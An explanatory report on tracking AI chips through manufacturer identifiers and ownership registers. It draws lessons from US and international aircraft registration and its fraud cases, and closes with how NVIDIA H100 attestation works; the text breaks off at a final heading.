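# Tracking AI Chips by Manufacturer Marking and Ownership Registration

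## What it takes to track an AI chip

Tracking AI chips means keeping a record of how many there are, who owns them and where they are. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are the processors that train and run large AI models. Companies install them in data centres by the thousand, and NVIDIA's H100 is the best-known example. In most tracking proposals, the maker gives each chip an identifier that is hard to remove, and an authority keeps a register that links the identifier to an owner and is updated with each sale. The usual model is aircraft, which each carry a permanent serial number from the builder and a registration from a state.

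An aircraft is plainly one object, though. A chip is less so, and some of the difficulty starts there.

### From die to rack

An AI chip is a set of parts, one inside the other. The innermost part is the die, a rectangle of silicon that carries the circuits. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces many dies on one round wafer and cuts them apart. A die needs fast memory close by to be useful in a data centre. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that follows the supply of AI hardware, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the logic die (the one that calculates) to feed it data quickly. Both rest on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that connects them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the leading AI chips are assembled using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The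 assembled unit is called the package.

*AI Capacity Constraints*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes the components of NVIDIA's H100. A graphics processing unit (GPU) die of 814 square millimetres sits in the middle, surrounded by six positions for memory. In the version for large servers, only five of these hold working memory, 16 gigabytes each, and a blank piece of silicon can fill the sixth to keep the package rigid.

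The package then goes onto a circuit board, together with the parts that supply its power. Some boards are cards that plug into an ordinary server slot, while others are modules that sit side by side on a larger baseboard. A server is the complete computer containing these boards, often eight of them, and a rack is the cabinet where a data centre stacks its servers.

These levels are harder to tell apart in newer products. According to *NVIDIA GB200 Supply Chain*, an overview by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, one GB200 module joins two GPUs to a CPU, the general-purpose processor that directs them. A server tray holds two modules, and an NVL72 rack holds 18 trays. If an official asks how many chips are in that rack, the operator could honestly answer 36 (counting modules), 72 (counting GPUs) or 108 (counting GPUs and CPUs).

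### Several numbers for one chip

Each level can have a number of its own. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the program with which administrators manage its GPUs, lists what software can read from a single accelerator:

- the serial number of the board, which matches the number printed on it
- a "GPU UUID", a unique identifier that matches no label on the board
- a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier", also unique to the GPU
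- the serial number of the chassis around the GPU, with slot, tray and module numbers for the GPU's position.

NVIDIA's manual describes the board's serial number as globally unique, but warns that several GPUs on one board might share it. Both statements can be true because the number identifies the board, not the individual processors on it. A register couldn't use slot and tray numbers to track hardware, because they identify a position in the cabinet and apply to whatever board a technician installs there.

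Whoever designs a register has to choose which of these numbers to record. An inspector can read the printed serial number without switching anything on. According to a guide from NVIDIA (2023), every one of its GPUs has a visible label with a bar code, although the position varies. Reading the UUID requires a powered machine and some trust in the software that displays it. Repairs and resale also complicate the choice. If an operator removes eight boards from a server and sells them, the chassis keeps its number, and a register that lists only servers would still show a full machine.

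Asking for "the serial number" is also too vague. In NVIDIA's sample of the data a server's management controller returns, the baseboard and the GPU show the same 13-digit number, the chassis field is empty, and the entry for the GPU's own board has no serial number. These may well be placeholder values, but a reporting form that did not name the level and the field would leave each operator to pick one.

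### From designer to cloud customer

The parts come from different firms, and the finished product then passes through several more. NVIDIA designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo build the boards into computers. Some of these computers go straight to data-centre operators, and others go through distributors and resellers. Cloud customers rent computing time over a network and never handle the hardware.

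Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, so a register might have no sale to record for most of these chips' lives.

Few companies and factories are involved in the early part of this chain. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that four designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Packaging therefore seems a good place to count AI chips, since a count of advanced dies would include many phone and computer processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical mechanisms for oversight, adds that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips of the more advanced generations (below 14 nanometres) as of 2023. It concludes that a chip registry would be easier to enforce than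 one for a commodity with many scattered producers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that someone who wanted untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art would first have to build a factory able to make them.

This concentration helps little once the chips are on sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which itself proposes tracking, acknowledges that firms produce millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have a wide range of civilian uses. An ownership rule has to cover every later buyer, including those who want to avoid registration, whereas a marking rule would bind only a handful of manufacturers.

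### Why governments want to know

The most immediate reason to track AI chips is export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports, released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). NVIDIA's annual report says the first restrictions on its A100 and H100 chips came slightly earlier, in August 2022, and covered Russia as well as China. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS's stated purpose was to restrict Beijing's ability to buy and make high-end chips critical for military advantage.

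The controls have since spread well beyond China. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

An export licence covers a chip's shipment, but the chip can later be diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that the licence did not authorise. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who possessed AI chips after export. Exporters check a buyer's name against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the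 list.

The CNAS researchers were arguing for security features in the chips themselves, so they had reason to stress the weakness of paper checks, but later events fit their account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that when BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, it cited the risk of diversion and added licence requirements for five whole countries. Officials who could see where individual chips went would have less need to treat a country as a single risk, which is roughly CNAS's argument to US policymakers for verifying chips' locations.

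Another reason to track chips is to help verify future international agreements on AI. If states agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and hardware is easier for an outsider to count than software. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. Chips are also physical goods that a government can withhold, and their performance is measurable. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a register of chips among its building blocks for locating computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares such a register to the accounting that inspectors do for nuclear material.

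The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect because the quantity of hardware that matters changes. As algorithms and chips improve, Heim and colleagues note, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so an exact count of chips would slowly become less informative about what their owners can do. They also warn that giving governments more visibility raises the chance of leaks of private or commercial information, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such regime.

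### Five questions

"Tracking" a chip covers at least five questions: which item is this, is it genuine, who owns it, where is it, and who is using it? Proposals differ in how far they separate these questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would put serial numbers, ownership history, location and declared purpose into one central database. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have owners register their chips and the chips' locations together, with the registration updated at each sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the registry and location tracking as two mechanisms. Thinking of them separately seems safer, even if all the entries end up in one file, because the information comes from different parties and goes out of date at different speeds.

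Marking identifies an individual item. The manufacturer assigns the identifier once, and it doesn't change as long as it stays on the item. Proving that the item is genuine is harder. A printed serial number isn't enough, because anyone who can read it can put it on another board. The marking has to let the chip do something that a copy cannot, such as sign a message with a device key, a secret number that the maker stores inside the chip.

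Registration is meant to show who owns a chip, which a number on the board cannot do because it stays the same when ownership changes. A register lists only the owner of record, the name that somebody reported. A leasing company may legally own a chip that a data-centre operator holds and a cloud customer uses, so the rules have to state which of them to register. A register also depends on each board having a unique number, because two boards with the same number would share one entry.

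A register may also list a chip's location, but that entry only records what someone declared on a certain date. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then sent them to China. Suppose a register had existed and every entry had been true on the day of installation, including the serial numbers and the shell company's ownership. If the company kept the title when it shipped the chips, a register updated only when ownership changed would still have listed them in Malaysia. To notice the move, someone would have had to check the chips' location again, by a visit or by electronic measurement.

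A chip's use can change while the board, its number, its owner and its address all stay the same. In export law, the "end user" is the party that operates the chip. In a cloud data centre, that is the data centre's operator, regardless of who rents the computing power. The US rule of November 2026 covers some of those renters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes. Evidence of such a change would be in the data centre's customer records, and BIS now expects exporters to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers.

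## How aircraft are marked and registered

The builder's serial number links an aircraft to its design and maintenance history until the aircraft is scrapped. The registration mark, the letters and numbers on the tail or fuselage, shows which state is responsible for the aircraft and changes if the aircraft moves to another state's register.

### The builder's data plate

eCFR's *Identification and Registration Marking* reproduces part 45 of the federal aviation regulations, which contains the US rules on marking, as it stood in August 2026. A manufacturer must attach a fireproof plate to each aircraft, showing the builder's name, model and serial number. The plate also carries the numbers of any type certificate (the regulator's approval of the design) and production certificate (its approval for the factory to build it). On most aircraft the plate is on the outside of the fuselage, where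 a person on the ground can read it. Airliners may have it near an entrance instead.

Only the firm that produced an aircraft may mark it, and only if the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is safe to operate. By attaching the identification plate, the builder therefore also states that the aircraft meets these conditions.

The manufacturer must attach the identification plate so that normal service is unlikely to deface it and an accident is unlikely to destroy it. Someone could still remove the plate with a screwdriver, so the law prohibits deliberate tampering. Nobody may remove, change or add identification data, or remove or install a plate, without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Because some repairs can't be done with the plate in place, mechanics may remove it without that approval if they use methods the FAA accepts, but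 nobody may then install it on a different aircraft.

Engines have their own plates, which also give the engine's power rating. Airlines routinely swap engines during maintenance, so an airframe's serial number doesn't reliably show which engines are on the aircraft. Propellers, propeller blades and hubs also need their own markings. On a hot-air balloon, the plate goes on the fabric envelope, and the basket and heater are each marked with the maker's name, a part number and a serial number.

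Marking requirements for smaller parts depend on how the parts are maintained. If the manufacturer's safety instructions set a replacement time or inspection interval for a part, as they do for the spinning discs inside a jet engine, each copy must have a unique serial number. Without one, a mechanic couldn't tell how much of a disc's permitted life remained. Replacement parts that other firms make with FAA approval need only the firm's name or symbol, a part number and the letters "FAA-PMA", unless they too have a set replacement time or inspection interval. Two copies of a part marked this way can therefore look identical. When a part is too small to mark, the manufacturer may attach the information to the part or its container.

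### The state's registration mark

The international rules come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Five short articles cover registration:

- Article 17 gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it.
- Article 18 rules out valid registration in more than one state at once, but allows an aircraft to move from one register to another.
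- Article 19 leaves the procedure for registration and transfer to each state's own law.
- Article 20 requires every aircraft that flies internationally to display its nationality and registration marks.
- Article 21 obliges a state to give other states, on demand, information about the registration and ownership of any aircraft on its register.

The Convention relies on national registers rather than a single world register. An aircraft can be validly registered in only one state at a time, and each state decides who may register aircraft and how carefully to check applicants.

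Annex 7 to the Convention sets the form of the marks and a standard certificate of registration. The certificate links the mark to the aircraft's serial number and lists the builder, the model, and the owner's name and address. Annex 7 also requires a fireproof plate near the main entrance, but this plate bears the registration mark. An airliner can therefore carry one fireproof plate that never changes and another that becomes obsolete when the aircraft is registered in another state.

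In the United States, the mark is the letter N followed by a registration number. On most fixed-wing aircraft it must be at least 12 inches high, in a colour that contrasts with the background. If an owner sells the aircraft to a buyer who cannot register it in the United States, the owner must remove the marks before delivery.

eCFR's *Registration required* allows an aircraft onto the US register only if it is not on a foreign register and its owner is eligible. Eligible owners are US citizens, permanent residents, some foreign-owned companies organised in the United States, and governments within the country. Under eCFR's *Invalid registration*, a registration is invalid from the start if the aircraft was on a foreign register at the time or the applicant was not the owner.

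Applying to register an aircraft is cheap and simple. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020). At the time, an applicant sent in a form, evidence of ownership such as a bill of sale, and five dollars. The FAA received about 71,000 applications in 2018, when its register held 294,221 aircraft.

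Instead of registering every aircraft that is waiting for a customer, a manufacturer or dealer may obtain a dealer certificate and use it for test flights and buyer demonstrations of any aircraft it owns. The certificate is not tied to a particular aircraft. There were 9,864 of these certificates in 2018, and GAO found that the FAA did not check whether the holders were in the business of making or selling aircraft.

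A register goes out of date unless something prompts owners to update it. In 2010 the FAA began requiring owners to re-register every three years, and gave itself the power to cancel the registration of any aircraft whose owner did not. FAA officials told GAO that renewals revealed unreported sales, exports and scrapped aircraft. The FAA (2022) later extended all certificates from three years to seven, though Congress had asked for this only for noncommercial general aviation (roughly, private flying). GAO had warned two years before the extension that longer intervals could reduce the benefit to data quality. Owners can apply for renewal in the six months before expiry, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations.

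The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration and return of Certificate* lists events that end a registration early, including registration abroad, destruction or scrapping of the aircraft, and the owner's loss of US citizenship. A transfer of ownership also ends the registration, so a buyer cannot take over the seller's certificate. These rules depend on somebody telling the FAA. GAO found that the FAA revoked one company's five registrations in 1971 but did not remove them from the register until 2019. The FAA had sent its notices to the original address, and they came back undelivered.

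### Why a certificate does not prove ownership

An American aircraft's registration certificate names its owner, but under section 44103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2014), it is "not evidence of ownership" in a proceeding where ownership is in dispute. The same section makes the certificate conclusive evidence of the aircraft's nationality for international purposes.

An aircraft is American because the FAA registered it, so an FAA certificate can settle its nationality for other states. Ownership comes from sales, inheritance and court judgments, which the FAA does not decide. *Aircraft Registration*, part 47 of the regulations, allows an aircraft to be registered only in its owner's legal name, but under the same part the FAA issues no certificate of ownership. In practice, according to GAO, the FAA registers the aircraft to whoever appears to be the owner from the application documents.

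One of GAO's cases shows the danger of making a registration certificate proof of ownership. An aircraft broker sent the FAA forged bills of sale and registration applications for more than 20 aircraft. He used the resulting certificates to apply for a $3 million bank loan, offering 22 aircraft he did not own as collateral. If a certificate had proved ownership, his forgeries would have given him a legal claim to other people's aircraft. The real owners kept their title, but one told investigators that he could not fly for two years because the register showed the broker's name.

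The registered owner may also have little to do with the aircraft from day to day. The US register contains no information on operators. Instead, the FAA requires owners to know who is operating their aircraft and where, and expects certain owners to answer questions about this within five business days. Some owners are trustees, such as banks, that hold legal title for somebody else. A foreigner who could not register an aircraft directly may have most of the financial benefit of such a trust, provided that people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents have no more than 25% of the power to direct the trustee. GAO counted roughly 3,300 of these "noncitizen trusts" in 2018.

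Lenders need more than a national certificate, particularly when their collateral can be flown abroad overnight. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol created the International Registry for this purpose. This electronic database, run from Dublin under ICAO's supervision, covers larger airframes, helicopters and engines. A lender or lessor registers its interest against the manufacturer's name, the model and the manufacturer's serial number. The registration mark would be unsuitable because it can change several times before the owner repays a loan. Engines have separate entries, so a lender can keep its claim on an engine that is moved to another aircraft.

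In general, an interest registered earlier takes priority over one registered later or not at all. A prospective lender can therefore search by serial number to see which registered interests would take priority over its own. The registry does not check whether claims are valid, so an entry shows only that someone has made a claim.

The Cape Town system also gives creditors some power over national registers. A borrower or lessee can sign an irrevocable deregistration and export request authorisation (IDERA) and file it with the aviation authority. The IDERA lets the named creditor have the aircraft deregistered and exported, typically after a default, without further consent from the borrower or lessee.

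### The address in the transponder

An aircraft also transmits an electronic identity by radio. Its transponder, the unit that answers air traffic control radar, uses a 24-bit address, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. ICAO allots blocks of addresses to states, and each state assigns them to aircraft on its register, so the address normally changes when the registration does.

Many aircraft also use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their position without waiting for a radar signal. The aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation and transmits it about twice a second with the 24-bit address. Anyone with an inexpensive receiver can pick up these messages, which is how public flight-tracking websites work. The messages carry no cryptographic signature, so a receiver cannot confirm from the message alone which aircraft sent it or whether the position is true, though controllers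 can compare the position with radar. A crew can also switch the transponder off, which stops the broadcasts even though the register still lists the aircraft's owner.

### A leased airliner leaves the US register

Suppose a US leasing company owns a Boeing 737 leased to an American airline. When the lease ends, the company leases the aircraft to a Canadian airline, which will put it on the Canadian register.

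Someone first has to ask the FAA to cancel the US registration. According to FAA's *Information to Aid in the Cancelation for Export*, the request has to identify the aircraft by its US registration number, manufacturer, model and serial number. The leasing company can make the request as the last registered owner. However, if a lender has an IDERA on file, the FAA can honour a request only from the party that the document authorises (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), so the leasing company might be unable to deregister its own aircraft alone.

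The FAA also needs to know that the export will not cut off other people's rights in the aircraft. The FAA's *Aircraft Registration* page asks for a release or consent for every outstanding security instrument, such as a mortgage, and for every unexpired lease of six months or more. Once the FAA has cancelled the registration, it notifies Canada, which can then register the aircraft without breaking the ban on dual registration.

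The owner of record also changes, although nobody has sold the aircraft. Canadian rules treat the party with legal custody and control of an aircraft as its owner for registration purposes, so the Canadian register will list the airline instead of the leasing company listed on the American register.

| Item | What happens to it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's serial number and data plate | Stay the same | Nobody |
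| Engine serial numbers and plates | Stay with each engine | Nobody |
| Legal title | Stays with the leasing company | Nobody |
| Nationality and registration mark | Change from American (N) to Canadian (C) | The leasing company or authorised lender requests cancellation; the FAA cancels; Canada assigns a new mark |
| Owner of record | Changes from the leasing company to the airline | The airline applies in Canada |
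| Certificate of registration | A Canadian certificate replaces the American one | Canada issues it |
| Transponder address | Changes to one from Canada's block | Canada assigns it; a technician enters it in the transponder |
| International Registry entries | Remain under the same serial numbers; the new lease replaces the old one | The parties to the leases |

The American rules also cover aircraft that are registered abroad before the FAA has removed them from its register. The person who owned the aircraft before the foreign registration has 21 days to notify the FAA, according to CustomsMobile. Until the notice arrives, both registers can list the aircraft, even though the law recognises only one registration.

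### What GAO found in the US register

GAO's main finding in 2020 was that the FAA generally took applicants at their word. Its staff checked that the form was complete and signed by the applicant, and that the documents did not contradict one another, but they did not verify the applicant's identity, ownership or address. In one case, an applicant registered an aircraft to a limited liability company with two members. One was listed under the name of an identity theft victim and the other as "John Doe". The registration stood for about a year, until the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FAA investigated the aircraft's operations abroad.

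Registrants' addresses were often unreliable, even when nobody had an obvious reason to lie. About 25,000, or 9%, did not match a valid address in the postal service's data. More than 2,000 registrations gave a mail drop but no physical address, which the FAA does not allow. At least 4,080 used the address of a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal documents on behalf of companies. In one of GAO's cases, a foreign government seized a US-registered aircraft on drug trafficking charges and operated it for nearly a year, until it crashed. The FAA wrote to the owner several times, but the registered agent refused all the letters.

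A truthful application could also leave the aircraft's ultimate owner unnamed. GAO counted 54,549 aircraft registered to limited liability companies and about 2,300 registered to likely shell companies. Another 4,200 or so belonged to corporations that met the citizenship rules through voting trusts, in which US citizens hold the voting rights of foreign shareholders. These structures are legal and have ordinary uses in business and tax planning, but they slow investigations. One drug enforcement official said he never managed to identify the aircraft's ultimate owner in two of his cases.

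Under a trust from 2010, a bank was the registered owner of an aircraft, which it held as trustee for a company in the British Virgin Islands. The company's postal address was a post office box in Switzerland. Directors of two other companies had signed the trust agreement illegibly, with no printed names. The beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns and controls the aircraft) was a wealthy foreign national, who gave up the aircraft to the US government in 2019 in a settlement without a finding of guilt.

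Other applicants acted as fronts. In 2014, the FAA accepted a registration from a US corporation that had bought an aircraft for entities with ties to the Sinaloa drug cartel. Law enforcement already knew of the scheme and seized the aircraft soon after the final payment.

GAO also searched the whole register for five warning signs, including registered agents' addresses, opaque ownership and matches with US sanctions lists. More than 17,000 of some 300,000 registrations had at least one sign, and about 90% of those had only one. GAO stressed that the signs do not prove wrongdoing. Its case studies cannot show how common fraud is, because it chose them to illustrate weaknesses. The search does show that the FAA could have found these registrations itself if it had kept its data in a usable form. Instead, it stored the names of trustees, shareholders and directors mostly as scanned images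 that its staff could not analyse in bulk.

FAA officials replied that the law did not require them to verify applications, and that they had the authority to collect information for that purpose but lacked the tools and resources. The registration fee had been $5 since 1964. Had it kept up with inflation, it would have been $41 by 2019. Buyers and lenders rely on public aircraft records, and in 2005 the FAA decided against collecting driver's licence and taxpayer numbers, partly because it would then have had to restrict access to the files.

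### What has changed since

The FAA agreed with all 15 of GAO's recommendations. As of December 2025, according to GAO, the FAA had completed four and part of a fifth. Three of the four were for a fraud risk assessment and an accompanying strategy. The fourth was for searchable electronic files, which the FAA had in place by 2024.

The FAA has made less progress with checking applicants. A new online system, released in December 2022, uses an outside service to verify applicants' information, but it permanently keeps only their name, physical address and statement of citizenship. The FAA concluded that it needed a new rule to collect more. Its registry office submitted a proposal in late 2024, and a year later the FAA's rulemaking office was still considering it. The higher fee was also pending there. In May 2024, Congress had passed a law ordering the FAA to carry out the recommendations,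 so the delay no longer comes from a lack of legal authority.

By contrast, Section 803 of the same law lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold their personal details from public view. In a July 2026 letter published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2026), operators supported the change, arguing that open ownership records can endanger government officials, medical patients and relief workers on sensitive flights.

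The concern is reasonable, and the police could still see names that are hidden from the public. But outsiders have helped to expose the register's faults. "Secrets in the Sky", a 2017 *Boston Globe* investigation, was among the reports that GAO cited as raising concerns before its own review. If fewer outsiders can see who owns an aircraft, more depends on the FAA's own checks, which it has yet to finish.

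### False registrations abroad and forged parts papers

Fraud can also involve a foreign register. In July 2025 the trade publication ch-aviation reported that five second-hand Boeing 777s had flown to Iran, which US sanctions largely prevent from buying such aircraft. They carried Madagascan registration marks, and the authorities in Madagascar opened an investigation into how the aircraft came to have them. An airport official can use the mark on the fuselage to identify which state to ask about an aircraft. Article 21 obliges that state to answer, but the answer can come too late if the operator needs the mark for only one flight.

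Buyers of aircraft parts often depend on paper certificates. A part normally comes with a release certificate, in which an approved manufacturer or repairer states that the part conforms to its design and is fit for use. AOG Technics, a London dealer, sold parts with forged certificates. The parts were for the CFM56, an engine used on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. In 2023, engineers at the maintenance arm of the Portuguese airline TAP noticed that a supposedly new part showed signs of wear. They asked Safran, one of the two companies that make the engine, which found that the certificate was not genuine.

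Airlines and repair shops then had to search their records for anything bought from AOG Technics, and they found suspect parts in more than 100 engines. The engines' data plates didn't help, because each plate still correctly identified its engine after undocumented parts were installed. Unique serial numbers on the parts would have let buyers check more of them against the manufacturer's production records. But US rules require such numbers only for critical parts, and many of the parts AOG Technics sold were small and cheap. Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted the firm's director, who pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025.

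## Identifiers printed on, fused into and stored in chips

AOG Technics could sell parts with forged papers because a paper certificate has no physical link to the part it describes. Chip makers have identifiers that are more closely tied to the hardware, ranging from a sticker on a server to a secret key inside the silicon. The most secure identifiers are less convenient because they work only in a running machine.

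### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant

No identifier can withstand every attacker, though proposals for chip tracking often call for "tamper-proof" ones. It helps to ask for two more modest properties instead. An identifier is tamper-evident if removing or altering it leaves traces that an inspector can find afterwards. It is tamper-resistant if removing or altering it requires rare skill, expensive equipment or accepting a high risk of destroying the chip.

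An identifier can be tamper-evident without being tamper-resistant, and vice versa. Anyone with pliers can break the numbered plastic seal on a shipping container, but the damage is obvious. A good lock may take a specialist hours to open but show no sign of it afterwards. Tamper evidence also depends on inspection, since a broken seal will go unnoticed in a warehouse that nobody visits.

Copying is a separate problem, since an identifier may be very hard to alter and still very easy to copy.

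How tamper-resistant an identifier must be depends on who might attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes commercial firms, which would mostly look for software weaknesses, from well-funded non-state groups, which could also physically attack selected chips. States with specialised laboratories could open a chip and edit its circuits, but even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The paper therefore argues that tamper evidence is a more realistic standard than absolute protection. It compares this to nuclear inspection, where inspectors rely on the fact that a state may be able to interfere with its own equipment but risks leaving signs that it did.

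### Labels and laser marks

The labels that makers put on servers and boards are the weakest identifiers, because anyone with a label printer can copy them. Ordinary stickers also peel off. A sticker that tears when peeled would make removal visible at very little cost, but it would protect only the surface underneath.

Laser marks are more durable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* describes how factories use them to track material through production. A laser first writes an identifier, typically 18 characters long, on the wafer. At the assembly plant, each package starts with a substrate, the small circuit board at its base, which has a square dot code giving its production lot and its position on the panel it came from. A camera scans this code at every stage of assembly. In the last packaging step, the plant scribes another unique code on the outside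 of the package and links it to the substrate's code.

The code on a finished package serves as a serial number, and an investigator with the assembly plant's records could also use it to find out when and on which machines the plant assembled the package. An inspector can read the code without powering the chip, but might have to take an installed accelerator apart to see it because the cooling hardware usually covers the package.

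Criminals have long altered the markings on the outside of chips. They erase the ink on a cheap chip and re-mark it as a more expensive grade, according to IEEE-USA InSight, published by the American branch of the engineers' association IEEE. One Florida firm sold the US Defense Department more than $15 million worth of re-marked chips. An engraved code is harder to remove than ink because it has to be ground off, and the grinding may be visible. But a counterfeiter with an engraving laser can still copy the code onto another package.

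Some companies sell tags that they say nobody can copy. DUST Identity suspends microscopic diamond particles in a transparent coating, where they settle in a random pattern that an optical reader can check. Aerocyonics uses a laser to write tiny structures into the material itself, which X-rays or terahertz waves can read even inside a finished package. These claims come from the firms themselves, speaking to Semiconductor Engineering, and need independent testing. The tags are still attractive for inspections because they need no power, and inspectors might be able to tag accelerators already in use, since a distributor can spray diamond dust onto existing parts.

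### The chip ID in the fuses

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the die, normally while testing the finished wafer and before cutting it up. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's horizontal and vertical position on the wafer. No two dies can come from the same spot on the same wafer, so the number is unique without a central numbering scheme. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* documents a simple example in a microcontroller, a much smaller kind of chip, where all of this fits into 64 bits.

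A package with several dies can contain several such numbers, so a register would have to specify one of them, presumably the logic die's.

An ECID is usually stored in a row of electronic fuses. The factory blows some of them and leaves others intact, and the pattern forms the number. A blown fuse cannot be restored. The blogger nacicankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that a forger with electrical access to the chip might therefore corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a number of their choice. To do that, they would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit with laboratory equipment, and a laboratory could later examine the chip for signs that it had been opened and resealed.

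Reading the number is much easier. The IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard for testing chips on finished circuit boards defines a register for the ECID. Engineers can read it through the board's test pins without opening the package, though the chip needs power. C.J. Clark, who chaired the standard's working group, told IEEE-USA InSight that the tools cost less than $250. Buyers could use them to compare the ECID with the markings on the package, and police could look for the ECIDs of stolen chips as they do for the serial numbers of stolen banknotes. Clark also ran a company that sells chip-testing technology, but his argument about re-marking is sound because a new mark on the package doesn't change the fuses inside.

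It is less clear whether AI accelerators follow the standard. Semiconductor Engineering reports that digital dies typically contain an ECID of some kind, but the test-tool vendor ASSET InterTech has written about how long the 2013 standard took to be adopted. nacicankaya thinks it very likely that TSMC's AI chips have ECIDs or an equivalent, but infers this from industry practice and cites no TSMC document. A maker can also lock a chip's test port before selling it, to protect the chip's secrets. Regulators can therefore expect most accelerators to have a die-level number, but they would need the maker to confirm its format and explain how to read it.

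### Serial numbers that software reports

Board serial numbers and UUIDs that software can read are the easiest identifiers to collect for a register that covers thousands of data centres. An administrator can send them to a regulator within minutes.

The regulator, however, receives only text from a computer that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could make the software report any number, including that of an accelerator that left the building months ago, without changing the number the manufacturer stored.

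An ECID has the same weakness if the operator reads it and passes it on. The fuses are hard to alter, but this helps only an inspector who reads them with trustworthy equipment. A regulator checking a chip remotely needs a response that the operator cannot fake.

### How a chip proves its identity

Public-key cryptography lets a chip with its own private key prove that it has the key without revealing it. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the mathematically related public key can check the signature. Nobody can sign with the public key or feasibly work out the private key from it. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip, so the maker issues a certificate, a file containing the chip's public key and signed with the maker's own key.

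In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how this works in NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA has published few details, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to infer parts of the design from the company's patents, its open-source drivers and the behaviour of a test machine. They report that NVIDIA burns a unique device key into the H100's fuses during manufacturing, and that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.

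The device key doesn't sign reports itself. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, to derive an attestation key. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Attestation follows these steps:

1. The verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the proof, collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver software. They form a chain from the attestation key, through the device key, up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
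2. The verifier checks each signature in the chain. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a manipulated driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a nonce, and asks for a report.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce and up to 64 measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings.
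5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

Suppose a smuggler removes a registered H100 from a server, installs an older card and programs the server to report the H100's serial number. He can also copy the certificates, since they are not secret, and replay a recording of an earlier attestation, but the recording contains the old nonce. According to Intel (2026), which runs an attestation service for NVIDIA GPUs, the nonce is 32 bytes long. That allows about 10<sup>77</sup> values, so in practice the verifier never sends the same one twice. Only a device with the right key can sign a report containing the new nonce.

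But the smuggler might still be running the H100 somewhere else, in which case he could forward the nonce to it and send back a valid answer. The attestation proves that the H100 is switched on and took part in the exchange, but not that it is in the server the verifier contacted. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) similarly notes that NVIDIA's mechanism provides no evidence of a machine's physical location. To detect the forwarding, a verifier would need more information, such as how long the answer takes to arrive.

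### If a key leaks or the maker cheats

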